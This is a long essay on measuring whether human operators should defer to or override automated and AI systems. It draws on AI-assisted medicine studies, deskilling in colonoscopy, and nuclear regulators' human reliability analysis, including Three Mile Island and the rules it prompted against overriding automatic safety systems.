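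Martin tentatively links radiologists' calibration to how much they benefit from AI. This is the closest evidence on professionals, but it does not concern overrides. An employer that tested calibration could check whether the test is repeatable by scoring each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered cases separately and comparing the results.

### Tests with planted errors

The most direct test mixes correct system outputs with deliberately wrong ones. The operator answers alone, sees the output and then gives a final answer. The tester scores responses to correct and wrong outputs separately, because an operator who accepts everything will do perfectly on the correct outputs and fail on all the wrong ones, and one who rejects everything will do the reverse.

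To convert these scores into override skill, an employer also has to know how often the system is wrong at work. Suppose there are two possible answers and the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. If an operator overrides a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones, then override skill is

*q* = *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

An operator might override 60 percent of a system's wrong outputs and 10 percent of its correct ones. In a test where 20 percent of the outputs are wrong, *q*, the share of overrides that are of wrong outputs, is 60 percent. At work, where the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the same behaviour gives a *q* of 24 percent. An employer that relied on the test's *q* would grant discretion to someone who ought to defer.

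Küper and colleagues gave a test of this kind to their dermatologists, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience. Each rated 24 lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the system was about 80 percent accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five randomly chosen images.

| AI's advice | Dermatologist's first answer | Cases | Correct final answers |
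|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Correct | Wrong | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists resisted most of the AI's bad advice but also ignored most of the good advice that would have corrected them. Their accuracy rose from 64 to 65 percent, when always following the AI would have raised it to 79 percent.

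This result does not support requiring deference to AI in dermatology clinics. The researchers chose the AI's error rate and placed its errors at random, rather than on the unusual lesions where a real system might fail and a specialist might notice. They also counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some "wrong" answers expressed doubt rather than disagreement.

The test was also too short to score individual dermatologists reliably. On average, they were initially right on only two or three of the five images where the AI was wrong, so one changed answer could move an individual's score by 33 to 50 percentage points. Liu, who also reanalysed these data, leaves the reliability of individual scores to future studies with more planted errors.

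A test needs correct AI outputs as well as errors, as Liu's reanalysis of a similar experiment illustrates. In that experiment, 244 people, mostly without expertise, classified works of art. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42), so a test made up only of errors would have favoured people who ignored advice. The pattern was weaker among the dermatologists.

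Wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists less often in one planted-error test. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, with wrong AI suggestions on 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers managed 82 and 46 percent. They did as well as the others when the AI was right, so they did not simply distrust it, but they still got most cases wrong when its suggestion was wrong.

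Employers should be careful about applying results from online volunteers to skilled staff. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and volunteers judged tutoring cases that came with AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the volunteers 76 percent.

### How many overrides are enough?

An employer can also score the overrides that staff make at work, which avoids an artificial test but takes longer. Suppose it wants to tell an operator whose override skill is 45 percent from one whose skill is 65 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of granting discretion to the first by luck, and wants an 80 percent chance of granting it to the second. The number of scored overrides it needs is approximately

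*n* = [ (1.645 √(*q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 √(*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>) ]²,

where *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.45 and *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.65. This comes to about 38 overrides, or 380 cases for someone who overrides 10 percent of the time. The pass mark would be 23 correct out of 38. About 4 percent of operators at 45 percent would reach it, and 77 percent of those at 65 percent. (The formula is an approximation, so the exact figure falls slightly short of 80.)

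In the earlier workplace of 100 operators, about three of the 80 weaker overriders and 15 or 16 of the skilled 20 would pass this test. If only the operators who passed could override, the workplace would gain about 430 of a possible 600 correct decisions over a mandate for every 1,000 cases each operator handled. Collecting the data would mean giving everyone discretion for 380 cases each, which would result in only about 76 fewer correct decisions across the whole workforce.

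Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Distinguishing an operator whose overrides are correct 48 percent of the time from one whose overrides are correct 55 percent of the time takes about 314 overrides, or 3,140 cases if the operator overrides 10 percent of them. But misjudging such operators also does less harm. At that override rate, the operator at 48 percent makes only four fewer correct decisions per 1,000 cases than if they had always deferred, so an employer could tolerate uncertainty about operators near the middle and concentrate on finding the very good and the very bad.

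That reasoning fails when one error is much worse than the other. In the earlier sepsis example, a nurse should be free to cancel treatment only if she is right more than 90 percent of the time. It takes about 184 overrides to distinguish a nurse who is right 95 percent of the time from one who is right 90 percent of the time, and a nurse might cancel treatment only a few times a month.

Rare events cause the same difficulty in experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, automation bias occurred about 7 percent of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but there may have been too few instances to detect an effect.

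### Missing outcomes and pooled scores

These numbers assume that someone finds out who was right about every override. If a hospital learns the answer for only half of them, an operator needs 760 cases rather than 380. A worse problem is bias, which arises when follow-up depends on the decision. A hospital that orders further blood tests only for patients the nurse still worries about will miss many of the infections she wrongly dismissed. It could instead have experts review a random sample of overrides. The average bail judge made about 110 overrides, which would have been more than enough for the first comparison above if detention had not hidden so many outcomes.

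An employer can make better use of short records by pooling them, with the same kind of shrinkage that Yu and colleagues applied to radiologists. Suppose an operator in the 100-person workplace has made ten overrides and been right in eight. The average override skill there is 49 percent. The true differences between operators have a variance of 0.0064, and the noise in a record of ten overrides has a variance of about 0.025. The operator's own record therefore gets a weight of

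0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.025) = 0.20,

and the estimate of his skill is about 55 percent rather than 80. After 38 overrides, the weight would rise to about one half.

Pooling gives more accurate estimates on average, but each person's estimate depends partly on their colleagues' results. Pooling also assumes that colleagues handle comparable cases. If the night shift gets sicker patients, its nurses could look worse because their cases are harder. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers who measure reliance often ignore task difficulty.

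### When the system or the cases change

Whether an operator should defer depends on the system as well as the operator. An operator might override 60 percent of wrong outputs and 2 percent of correct ones. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, 61 percent of this operator's overrides are correct. If an update cuts the system's error rate to 2 percent, that figure falls to 38 percent. The operator is as discerning as before but should now defer. Moving the system to a ward where it makes fewer errors would have the same effect.

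A system can also get worse, and people may be slow to notice. In another study that Liu reanalysed, 100 people chose moves in 30 chess problems with advice from an AI. For one group, the share of good advice dropped from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth problem. That group chose good moves about 70 percent of the time in the ten problems before the change, 21 percent in the next five and 33 percent in the last five. The quality of the answers they gave before seeing the advice did not fall in the same way. A score from the first 20 problems would have poorly predicted performance on the last ten, so an employer would have to retest staff after any substantial update.

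### Does using AI erode skill?

An operator's ability could fade too, particularly if a system takes over work they used to do unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The study followed 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to spot polyps. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors continued to perform some examinations without it.

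The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). The rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

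The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over those months could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

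The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the decline was larger in centres with higher starting rates. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern even if AI had no effect. In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating".

In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation. They suggest that when AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills staff need when the system is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

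A later trial in Norway did not find a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. That share went from 28.3 percent before AI to 27.2 percent after its removal among the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9 to 36.3 percent among the seven inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

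The two studies are compatible if the skill loss is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

The Norwegian results also show how unreliable individual scores can be. One inexperienced doctor found a polyp in 4 of 14 examinations in the last phase, so finding one in just one more examination would have raised the rate by 7 percentage points. In the trial, six of the 13 doctors counted as having lost skill and five as having gained it, but chance could account for much of the apparent change.

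Neither study measured overrides. But operators cannot correct a system's omission unless they notice what it missed, so they would probably catch fewer errors if their unaided detection declined. An employer that had granted them discretion based on an old score might not notice the decline.

### What a mandate hides

Staff under a strict mandate never override the system, so an employer cannot tell from its ordinary records whether a mandate that was justified when it began still is. The employer could recover some of the missing information by collecting shadow decisions, in which operators record their own answer to a sample of cases before they see the system's output, then record whether they would override it. The system's answer still stands, and someone later checks which answers were right.

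Both questions are necessary. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, the nurse was right in 40 percent of her disagreements with the system but 50 percent of her overrides. Her first answers alone would have underestimated how often her overrides were right, because she deferred to the system in many of the cases where she was wrong.

Shadow decisions take time, and operators may put less thought into an answer that will not affect anyone. A mandate can also make it harder to tell whether the system was right. If every flagged patient receives antibiotics, a recovery does not show whether the patient had an infection, so the hospital would need a test result or an expert review to find out.

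A blinded sample avoids some of these problems. The employer hides the system's output for a random selection of cases and lets operators decide alone, as the Polish endoscopists did on days when the AI was off. Because the decisions are real, operators have every reason to try, and the employer can compare their decisions with the hidden outputs. The sample measures unaided skill, but not how operators respond to the system's advice. It also exposes patients to any errors the system would have prevented. For the most dangerous decisions, an employer could instead use old cases with known outcomes and plant errors, since nobody would act on the answers.

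### Objections to sorting staff by score

Operators could object that a score is partly luck. In the 38-override test, four or five of the 20 skilled operators would fail and have to defer, even though their overrides would help. They would have a fair complaint if the decision was permanent or affected their pay. If they could keep making shadow decisions, they would have a way to earn discretion later.

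Staff could also game the score. An operator judged only on the share of overrides that are correct can improve it by overriding only the most obvious errors. A better measure is the net number of correct decisions the operator adds, which is correct overrides minus incorrect ones. Someone who overrides 2 percent of cases and is right in 90 percent of them adds 16 per 1,000 cases, while someone who overrides 10 percent and is right in 65 percent adds 30. Planted errors can also give a misleading score, because operators who recognise a test may check outputs more carefully than on an ordinary shift.

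Scoring every disagreement creates a detailed record of an employee's mistakes. Using that record for discipline would distort the scores, just as a penalty for wrong overrides does. An employer could reduce this problem by restricting who sees individual results and using them only to decide how much discretion and what training each employee gets. European data protection law already requires employers to collect personal data for a specified purpose and keep only what that purpose requires.

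Employment law could limit what an employer does with the scores. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can prohibit a test that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex unless the employer shows that the test is job-related and necessary. A score based on actual overrides would be easier to defend on those grounds than a questionnaire about trusting machines, if the employer had accounted for differences in the cases people handled. The EU AI Act would generally also class an AI system as high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate workers or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour.

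An employer could use the same data to change the advice operators receive instead of restricting some operators. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang designed a system that learns from a person's past decisions, confidence and responses to advice, and makes recommendations only where they are likely to help and the person is likely to accept them. It improved results in tests on real datasets, but the people in those tests were simulated.

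## How nuclear safety cases support claims about operators

A reactor designer has to argue that operators will act correctly years before anyone has hired them, so it cannot score their decisions on the job, as a hospital can score a nurse's overrides once she has started using an automated system. When the Japanese company Hitachi-GE sought British approval for the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (UK ABWR), it listed 206 human-based safety claims, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of Human Factors* (2018). One was that, in certain faults, a control-room operator would vent the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, in time to prevent damage to the fuel and failure of the containment.

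Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If the main cooling methods fail, for example because the plant has lost its electricity supply, steam can build up until the containment breaks. An operator can relieve the pressure by venting the containment. To persuade a regulator that the operator will do this, the company has to establish what the action involves, how it could fail and how often.

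### Defining the action and ranking its importance

In its guide on human reliability analysis, the study of how and how often people fail at a task, ONR expects licensees to begin by identifying every action on which safety depends. Some of these actions take place long before an accident. For example, a technician who miscalibrates a gauge may leave a safety system unable to start months later. Other actions can cause a fault if done wrongly, and others, such as venting, are responses to one. For each action, the licensee should specify what the operator must achieve, who acts, what prompts the action, how soon it must be complete, where it takes place and what equipment it requires.

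The licensee then classifies the action by the safety function it serves, much as it would classify a pump or a valve. Venting serves long-term heat removal, one of the reactor's fundamental safety functions. Hitachi-GE also ranked actions by a measure called risk achievement worth:

risk achievement worth = (risk if the action always fails) / (risk as normally estimated).

A value of 2 means that the plant's risk would double if operators always failed to perform the action. At the UK ABWR, the risk of core damage would rise by 97 percent if operators always failed at the highest-ranked response to a fault. ONR considered that increase small because such figures are often in the hundreds or thousands of percent.

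Ranking operator actions by risk can leave important ones without enough analysis. ONR's inspector noted that it tends to pick out similar tasks around a few pieces of equipment. An action that operators will almost never need also adds little to the calculated risk. It will be unfamiliar when they do need it, so the guide calls for more evidence that they can perform it. ONR is equally wary of the argument that a plant would be safe enough even if its operators always failed. That argument gives the licensee no reason to improve the task, and it assumes the analysts have found every relevant error.

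### Analysing the task

Next, the licensee breaks the action into steps and considers how each could go wrong. In Hitachi-GE's analyses, the operator typically notices an alarm, confirms that it is genuine, decides what to do, acts, checks that each action worked, checks that the plant has responded, and corrects any mistake those checks reveal. An operator would catch a false alarm at the second step, so an analysis without that step would not cover one form of over-reliance.

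ONR also expects analysts to consider violations, which it defines as deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule. Overriding an automatic system against instructions would be a violation. Analysts therefore cannot assume that operators will follow a rule to defer to the system. ONR reminds inspectors that British courts expect employers to think about risks that are not obvious, including those that arise when people act outside their training and procedures.

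The licensee must compare the time an action takes with the time available. ONR's (2022) assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor proposed for Britain, describes a case in which this comparison changed the design. After a loss of coolant, the plan for keeping a damaged core inside the reactor vessel required an operator to restore power to certain valves by hand at the equipment itself. The analysis showed that the operator could not do this in time, so the designer moved the controls to allow remote operation.

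Walking through a task in the real plant gives more convincing evidence than discussing it around a table with design drawings. ONR may want highly realistic trials for an action that is new, complex or especially important. It is cautious about records from operating plants because staff may not report all their failures.

### Estimating how often operators fail

Performance shaping factors are features of the task, equipment, training or setting that make error more or less likely. They include alarms, written procedures, workload, staffing and the layout of the controls. Some change during an accident, such as when smoke spreads or instruments fail. The licensee should look for ways to improve these factors before using them to estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at the task.

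Hitachi-GE's analysts took a basic error probability for each step and multiplied it by a number for each factor:

human error probability = basic probability × *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × …

Suppose that an operator normally misreads a display once in 1,000 attempts, and that stress and the complexity of the situation each double the chance of error. The estimate becomes 4 in 1,000. If an action has five such steps and the operator has no chance to correct a mistake, the chance of failing at least one step is

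1 − (1 − 0.004)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.02,

or about 1 in 50.

The company's method had eight factors, but the company left out four (experience and training, procedures, fitness for duty, and work processes) because they depend on how a future licensee runs the plant. Experience and fitness for duty are obvious reasons why one operator might do better than another, so the company made its estimates knowing very little about the operator.

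ONR paid an independent consultancy to recalculate a sample of the company's probabilities with a different method. The sample ranged from about 1 failure in 1,800 attempts to nearly 1 in 4, and the two sets of results were similar. This check helped guard against the company choosing an optimistic method, but it did not show that real operators fail at those rates, because two methods can agree when they share the same weaknesses. ONR acknowledged one such weakness, that the underlying data come from control rooms with traditional dials and switches, while the UK ABWR also uses computer screens.

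### When one failure makes the next more likely

A safety case often relies on operators taking several actions in the same accident. If they miss the first, they may be more likely to miss the second, a link known as dependence. Hitachi-GE looked for dependence by asking whether two actions were close together in time, involved similar tasks, relied on the same cues or fell to the same people. An operator who has misunderstood an accident may make several mistakes as a result, and a colleague who reads the same misleading gauge may make them too.

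The usual way to put a number on dependence comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Let *N* be the chance that a person would fail at the second action if the first had no effect on it. THERP gives the chance of failing at the second action after failing at the first as

*w* + (1 − *w*)*N*,

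where *w* is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. In effect, *w* is the chance that the first failure makes the second certain. Swain and Guttmann set these weights by judgement, and the analyst has to decide which level applies.

A licensee can reduce the dependence between two operator actions by changing the task. ONR's guide suggests having the operator use different instruments for the two actions, or making different people responsible for them.

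### Over-reliance on automatic protection

Dependence can also arise between a person and a machine. In its guide, ONR asks licensees to look for "over-reliance on engineered or automated protection" that would make a claimed operator action insufficiently reliable, which it calls human-system dependence. An operator who expects a system to catch every fault may watch the instruments less closely, and so fail to act on the rare occasion the system misses one.

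Suppose an automatic system misses 1 dangerous event in 100, and a person working without it would also miss 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same event only 1 time in 10,000. THERP's formulas show how quickly that rate rises as dependence increases. The formulas were made for successive human actions, so applying them to automation is only an illustration.

| Dependence | THERP formula | Chance that the person misses an event the automation has missed | Chance that both miss an event |
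|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

With high dependence, the combination fails about 50 times as often as it would if the two were independent. Better unaided skill would hardly help. If the person working alone missed only 1 event in 1,000, both would still miss about 1 in 200 under high dependence. Reducing dependence from high to low, with no change in skill, would cut joint failures to about 1 in 1,700. Testing operators without automation therefore cannot support the combined claim by itself. The licensee also needs to see how operators who are used to the automation perform when it fails.

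In its guide, ONR covers part of this need by asking analysts to consider equipment failures, such as an alarm that does not sound, and how operators would discover them. But it asks for adjusted error probabilities where a sequence contains several human actions, and gives no equivalent calculation for a person's reliance on a machine. Over-reliance therefore enters the safety case mainly as something to identify and design out. Hitachi-GE's four questions about dependence likewise compared one human action with another. The company separately examined how operators would notice a failed display or automatic system and find the information elsewhere. This addresses whether operators could notice a failure, but an operator who relies heavily on automation may not check for one.

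The UK HPR1000 provides a small but real example of reliance on a faulty system. Its designer proposed software that would diagnose faults for the control-room crew. In videos of trials, ONR's inspector saw a crew reluctant to switch the software off even when they knew it was faulty, because its display brought together data they found useful. Showing the same data elsewhere would have removed that reason to keep it on. ONR accepted the software in principle but left the licensee to demonstrate that crews could use it properly.

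### A limit on the combined claim

Even after adjusting for dependence between actions, a licensee can multiply several small probabilities and get an implausibly small result. If three independent actions each fail once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together only once in a million. But a high workload or a poor safety culture could affect all three at once, and at such low probabilities, errors that nobody predicted may matter more than those in the calculation.

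ONR therefore expects licensees to apply a human performance limiting value, which is the lowest combined probability of human failure they may claim. Its guide does not specify this value, but suggests that inspectors look more closely at any claim, single or combined, of less than 1 failure in 100,000. A licensee that chose that figure as its limit would have to claim 1 in 100,000 instead of the one in a million above. Licensees must still analyse the dependence between actions before applying the limit.

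The limit gives little protection against over-reliance on automation, because it applies to the human part of the claim. In the earlier example, the safety case claims only that a person will miss no more than 1 event in 100, which is well within the limit. The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from multiplying this by the automation's failure rate. An inspector would have to question whether the two failure rates are independent.

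### The first 30 minutes

The simplest way to avoid depending on operators is to automate the response to a fault, and British regulators expect this for faults that develop quickly. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) sets out the principle that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" once the safety system starts. A designer might meet it by providing a tank large enough to cool the reactor for that long without anyone opening another valve.

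ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes at the start of an accident, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they understand what has happened. The 30-minute figure is a design rule that forces companies to build systems with enough capacity. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from measuring how long operators need.

Analysts time operators' actions from the moment the plant signals that the safety system is needed. Suppose that happens at noon, and analysts estimate that the crew would take 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and choose a response. The licensee still cannot ordinarily claim any operator action before 12:30. If the action takes five minutes and the system it starts must be running by 12:50 to make the plant safe, the crew finishes at 12:35 with 15 minutes to spare. If the diagnosis took 40 minutes, the action would begin at 12:40 and the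 margin would shrink to five minutes.

The rule makes it less important whether the crew on duty is fast or slow, but it has limits. It applies to design basis faults, the ones a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. Analysts who calculate overall risk use their best estimate of when operators would act, and separate expectations apply to severe accidents. Older plants may rely on earlier action if the licensee can justify it. ONR also accepts faster action on simpler tasks. For example, a crane driver who is already controlling a load, hears a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane does not need half an hour. ONR warns that time is never the only influence on performance. An operator with plenty of time can still follow a bad procedure, for example.

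Automating the early response also changes what operators have left to do. The company's safety case for the UK ABWR did not rely on operators to intervene in the first 30 minutes of a fault, and many of its claims about later actions were for simple responses after an automatic system had failed. Reliance on automation would do the most harm in these situations. They should also be rare, so operators will get most of their practice in training.

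### Three Mile Island and the rule against overriding

Under the 30-minute principle, operators need not act early, but they can still choose to. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. Within minutes, the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from another.

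They did so because the water level was high and rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank while the reactor itself was losing water. An indicator light also led them to think the relief valve was closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

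The NRC responded with what amounts to a deference rule. In April 1979 bulletins, it told plant owners to change their procedures and training so that operators would not override automatic safety systems. Operators could still intervene if leaving a system on would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. They could also stop the emergency pumps once measurements showed that the reactor no longer needed them. Under one test, the pumps had to have run for 20 minutes and the water had to be at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure. If operators could not keep that margin after stopping the pumps, they had to restart them.

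This rule is easier to justify than most of the workplace rules described earlier, because one of the two possible mistakes is much more harmful than the other. Suppose that wrongly stopping the cooling does 99 times as much harm as needlessly leaving it on. By the earlier formula, an operator's decisions to stop it would have to be right more than 99 percent of the time to do more good than harm. Few operators could show such a record, and real accidents are too rare to build one, so the regulator did not need to know which operators had the best judgement.

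The accident is weaker evidence against operators' judgement than it first appears, because the crew were following training that directed their attention to the wrong measurement, not ignoring their instructions on a hunch. The NRC corrected this by giving operators better measurements to follow. An operator could check the temperature margin without deciding whether their own judgement was good enough to justify an exception. A hospital could write exceptions to a sepsis protocol the same way, by naming a test result or a condition such as kidney failure.

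In Britain, ONR wants designers to build much of this rule into the plant. Operators should be able to start a safety system before it starts automatically, and to restore one that has failed. But during the first 30 minutes, they should not be able to disable or weaken a working system while a protection signal still requires it. Equipment enforces this one-way override, so it does not depend on operators' obedience. However, a faulty sensor could create a false demand, and ONR would still treat a system that responded to it as working correctly. The arrangement therefore suits systems that do little harm when they run unnecessarily. Hart's case suggests that it may not suit a sepsis alert that triggers a large dose of fluids.

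### What ONR accepted before the plant had operators

ONR's assessment of the UK ABWR shows how much evidence a regulator may accept at the design stage. The inspector chose the venting claim and tried to trace it from the safety function to the evidence that an operator could perform the task. The paperwork linked the claim to its function, the relevant faults and the equipment. The inspector then checked two of the company's reports for evidence of performance. One identified the action but did not show that anyone could do it. The other summarised trials in a mock-up of the control room and concluded that participants had completed all the tasks in good time without difficulty, but it did not give the time available and the time taken for each claim.

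ONR called this a "significant gap" in the route from claim to evidence, but judged that the company had supported its claims well enough for this stage. Other analyses showed that the division of work between people and machines was sound, and the company had found 15 more tasks that it could automate. In a separate report, it had compared the time needed for actions included in its risk calculations with the time available. ONR also needed to decide only whether the design left enough room to fix any problems that later tests might reveal, which is a more modest question than whether operators would succeed.

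| Subject | What ONR accepted in 2018 | What it left to a future licensee |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | The basic layout, after experienced operators had tried a static mock-up | The detailed design and realistic trials |
| Error probabilities | The method and its cautious estimates | The effects of training, procedures and computer screens |
| Dependence | The analysis of links between human failures | The effects of crew structure, training and procedures |
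| Workload | An early estimate for a few demanding situations | Measurements in a simulator |
| Maintenance | A general treatment of likely errors | Detailed analysis of particular tasks |

Some of the accepted evidence was weak. For the workload estimate, the company held one workshop in which two operators, one Japanese and one British, rated the demands of five accident scenarios. They had 43 years of control-room experience between them. Two people's opinions can expose an obviously impossible task, but they reveal very little about how a whole workforce would cope. The company had also redesigned the main controls partway through the assessment, so it had no finished control room in which to run better trials. It also revised its error probabilities too late to include them fully in its main risk calculations. A separate check showed that the new figures would significantly increase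 the estimated risk, particularly when the reactor was shut down, although the company maintained that the total would stay low.

ONR concluded that a company could build and operate the reactor safely in Britain, and raised no formal findings on human factors. It relied on a future licensee to finish the work. No licensee has done so, because in 2020 Hitachi abandoned its plan to build the reactor in Wales. A licensee would have needed to check the designer's assumptions against its real crews and procedures. ONR recommends keeping a schedule of every action the safety case relies on, with the training and equipment each one requires, so that a later change does not undermine a claim unnoticed.

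The UK HPR1000's designer handled the same uncertainty differently. It had about 1,200 human-based safety claims, far too many to study each in depth, so it tested how much the plant's safety depended on its estimates of human error. It set every human error probability in its risk calculations to 1 in 100, and the design still met ONR's most demanding risk targets. This argument is stronger than a claim that operators are excellent, because it requires them only to be reasonably reliable.

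But the test does not cover heavy reliance on automation. In the high-dependence example, a person misses half of the events that the automation misses, which is far more than 1 in 100. ONR also criticised the designer's analysis for not properly modelling how one error could affect later ones, but accepted further calculations as enough for now. It approved the human factors case and left 15 findings for the licensee to resolve.

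### How the American review differs

In the United States, the NRC reviews a designer's human factors programme against published criteria. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* divides the work into 12 elements, including task analysis, staffing, the treatment of important human actions, procedures, training, and tests of the finished control room. In Britain, ONR sets out what a safety case should achieve and lets the company choose how to argue for it. A British applicant therefore has more freedom than an American one, but it has to defend its choice of method and knows less precisely what reviewers will look for.

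Both regulators let companies postpone some of the evidence. The NRC has certified reactor designs before their control rooms were complete, on condition that the later work met criteria agreed at certification. ONR more often records what remains to be done and expects the licensee to propose how to do it. In both countries, the most direct evidence about operators comes late, when a trained crew can be tested in a realistic control room.

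## How nuclear evidence handles differences between operators

A human error probability is a single figure for a task, even though the people who perform the task differ. Analysts usually give a range around it. In Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the source of the dependence formulas described earlier, the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution, which forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A number called the error factor sets the width:

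5th percentile = median / error factor

95th percentile = median × error factor.

A median of 0.003 with an error factor of 3 gives a range of 0.001 to 0.009, or 1 to 9 failures per 1,000 attempts.

### People or the task?

Swain and Guttmann meant their ranges to cover real variation among people and working conditions, as well as the analyst's uncertainty about the right figure. If the whole range came from differences between people, one operator in 20 would fail more than 9 times in 1,000 attempts, and the plant could become safer by finding and retraining that person. Replacing one operator with another would not help if the whole range came from uncertainty about the task, because every operator would fail at the same unknown rate, with a 1 in 20 chance that the rate was above 9 in 1,000.

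The truth probably lies in between. If the two sources are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale:

(ln *E*)² = (ln *E*<sub>people</sub>)² + (ln *E*<sub>task</sub>)²,

where *E* is the overall error factor and the other two are the error factors each source would produce alone. Suppose an operator at the 95th percentile fails four times as often as one at the 5th. That gives *E*<sub>people</sub> a value of 2, and differences between people account for (ln 2 / ln 3)², or about 40 percent, of the variance. But the published range of 0.001 to 0.009 is equally consistent with a share of zero or 100 percent.

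To measure the share, a licensee would have to watch each operator perform the task many times. In 1,000 attempts, an operator at the bottom of the range would make about one mistake and an operator at the top about nine. Operators do not vent a reactor containment that many times, even in a simulator, so the range for rare actions rests largely on expert judgement. A licensee cannot use it to determine whether its weakest operator is good enough.

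### Making operators more alike

The nuclear industry mostly tries to reduce differences between operators rather than measure them. In the United States, the NRC licenses control-room operators individually. Each must pass a medical, a written exam and an operating test, and the licence covers only a particular plant. Operators keep training and taking tests for as long as they hold the licence. In Britain, the licensee assesses and appoints the people who control operations that affect safety. Operators work from written procedures that set out the same steps for everyone, and they work in crews, so a supervisor may catch one person's mistake.

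Examinations set a minimum standard, which helps support a claim about nearly every operator. But a pass is evidence of competence only in what the examiners tested, which may not include false alarms.

Crews may also give less protection against automation failures than their size suggests. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that an automated system had failed to flag. Computer screens can make supervision harder too. Frazer Nash / ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020) notes that in an older control room, a supervisor can see an operator walk to a panel and knows which equipment the operator is about to use. The supervisor doesn't get that warning when the operator does everything from one screen.

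Most performance shaping factors describe the work because designers can change it and don't know who will do it. A plant may run for 60 years, and its safety case has to cover whoever is on shift. *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), an ONR guide for inspectors, notes that British law requires employers to adapt work to the individual. In practice, the guide recommends that licensees describe the capabilities and characteristics of the user population. Designers can use that description to put every switch within the shortest operator's reach, but it will not identify an operator who is slow to doubt a wrong diagnosis.

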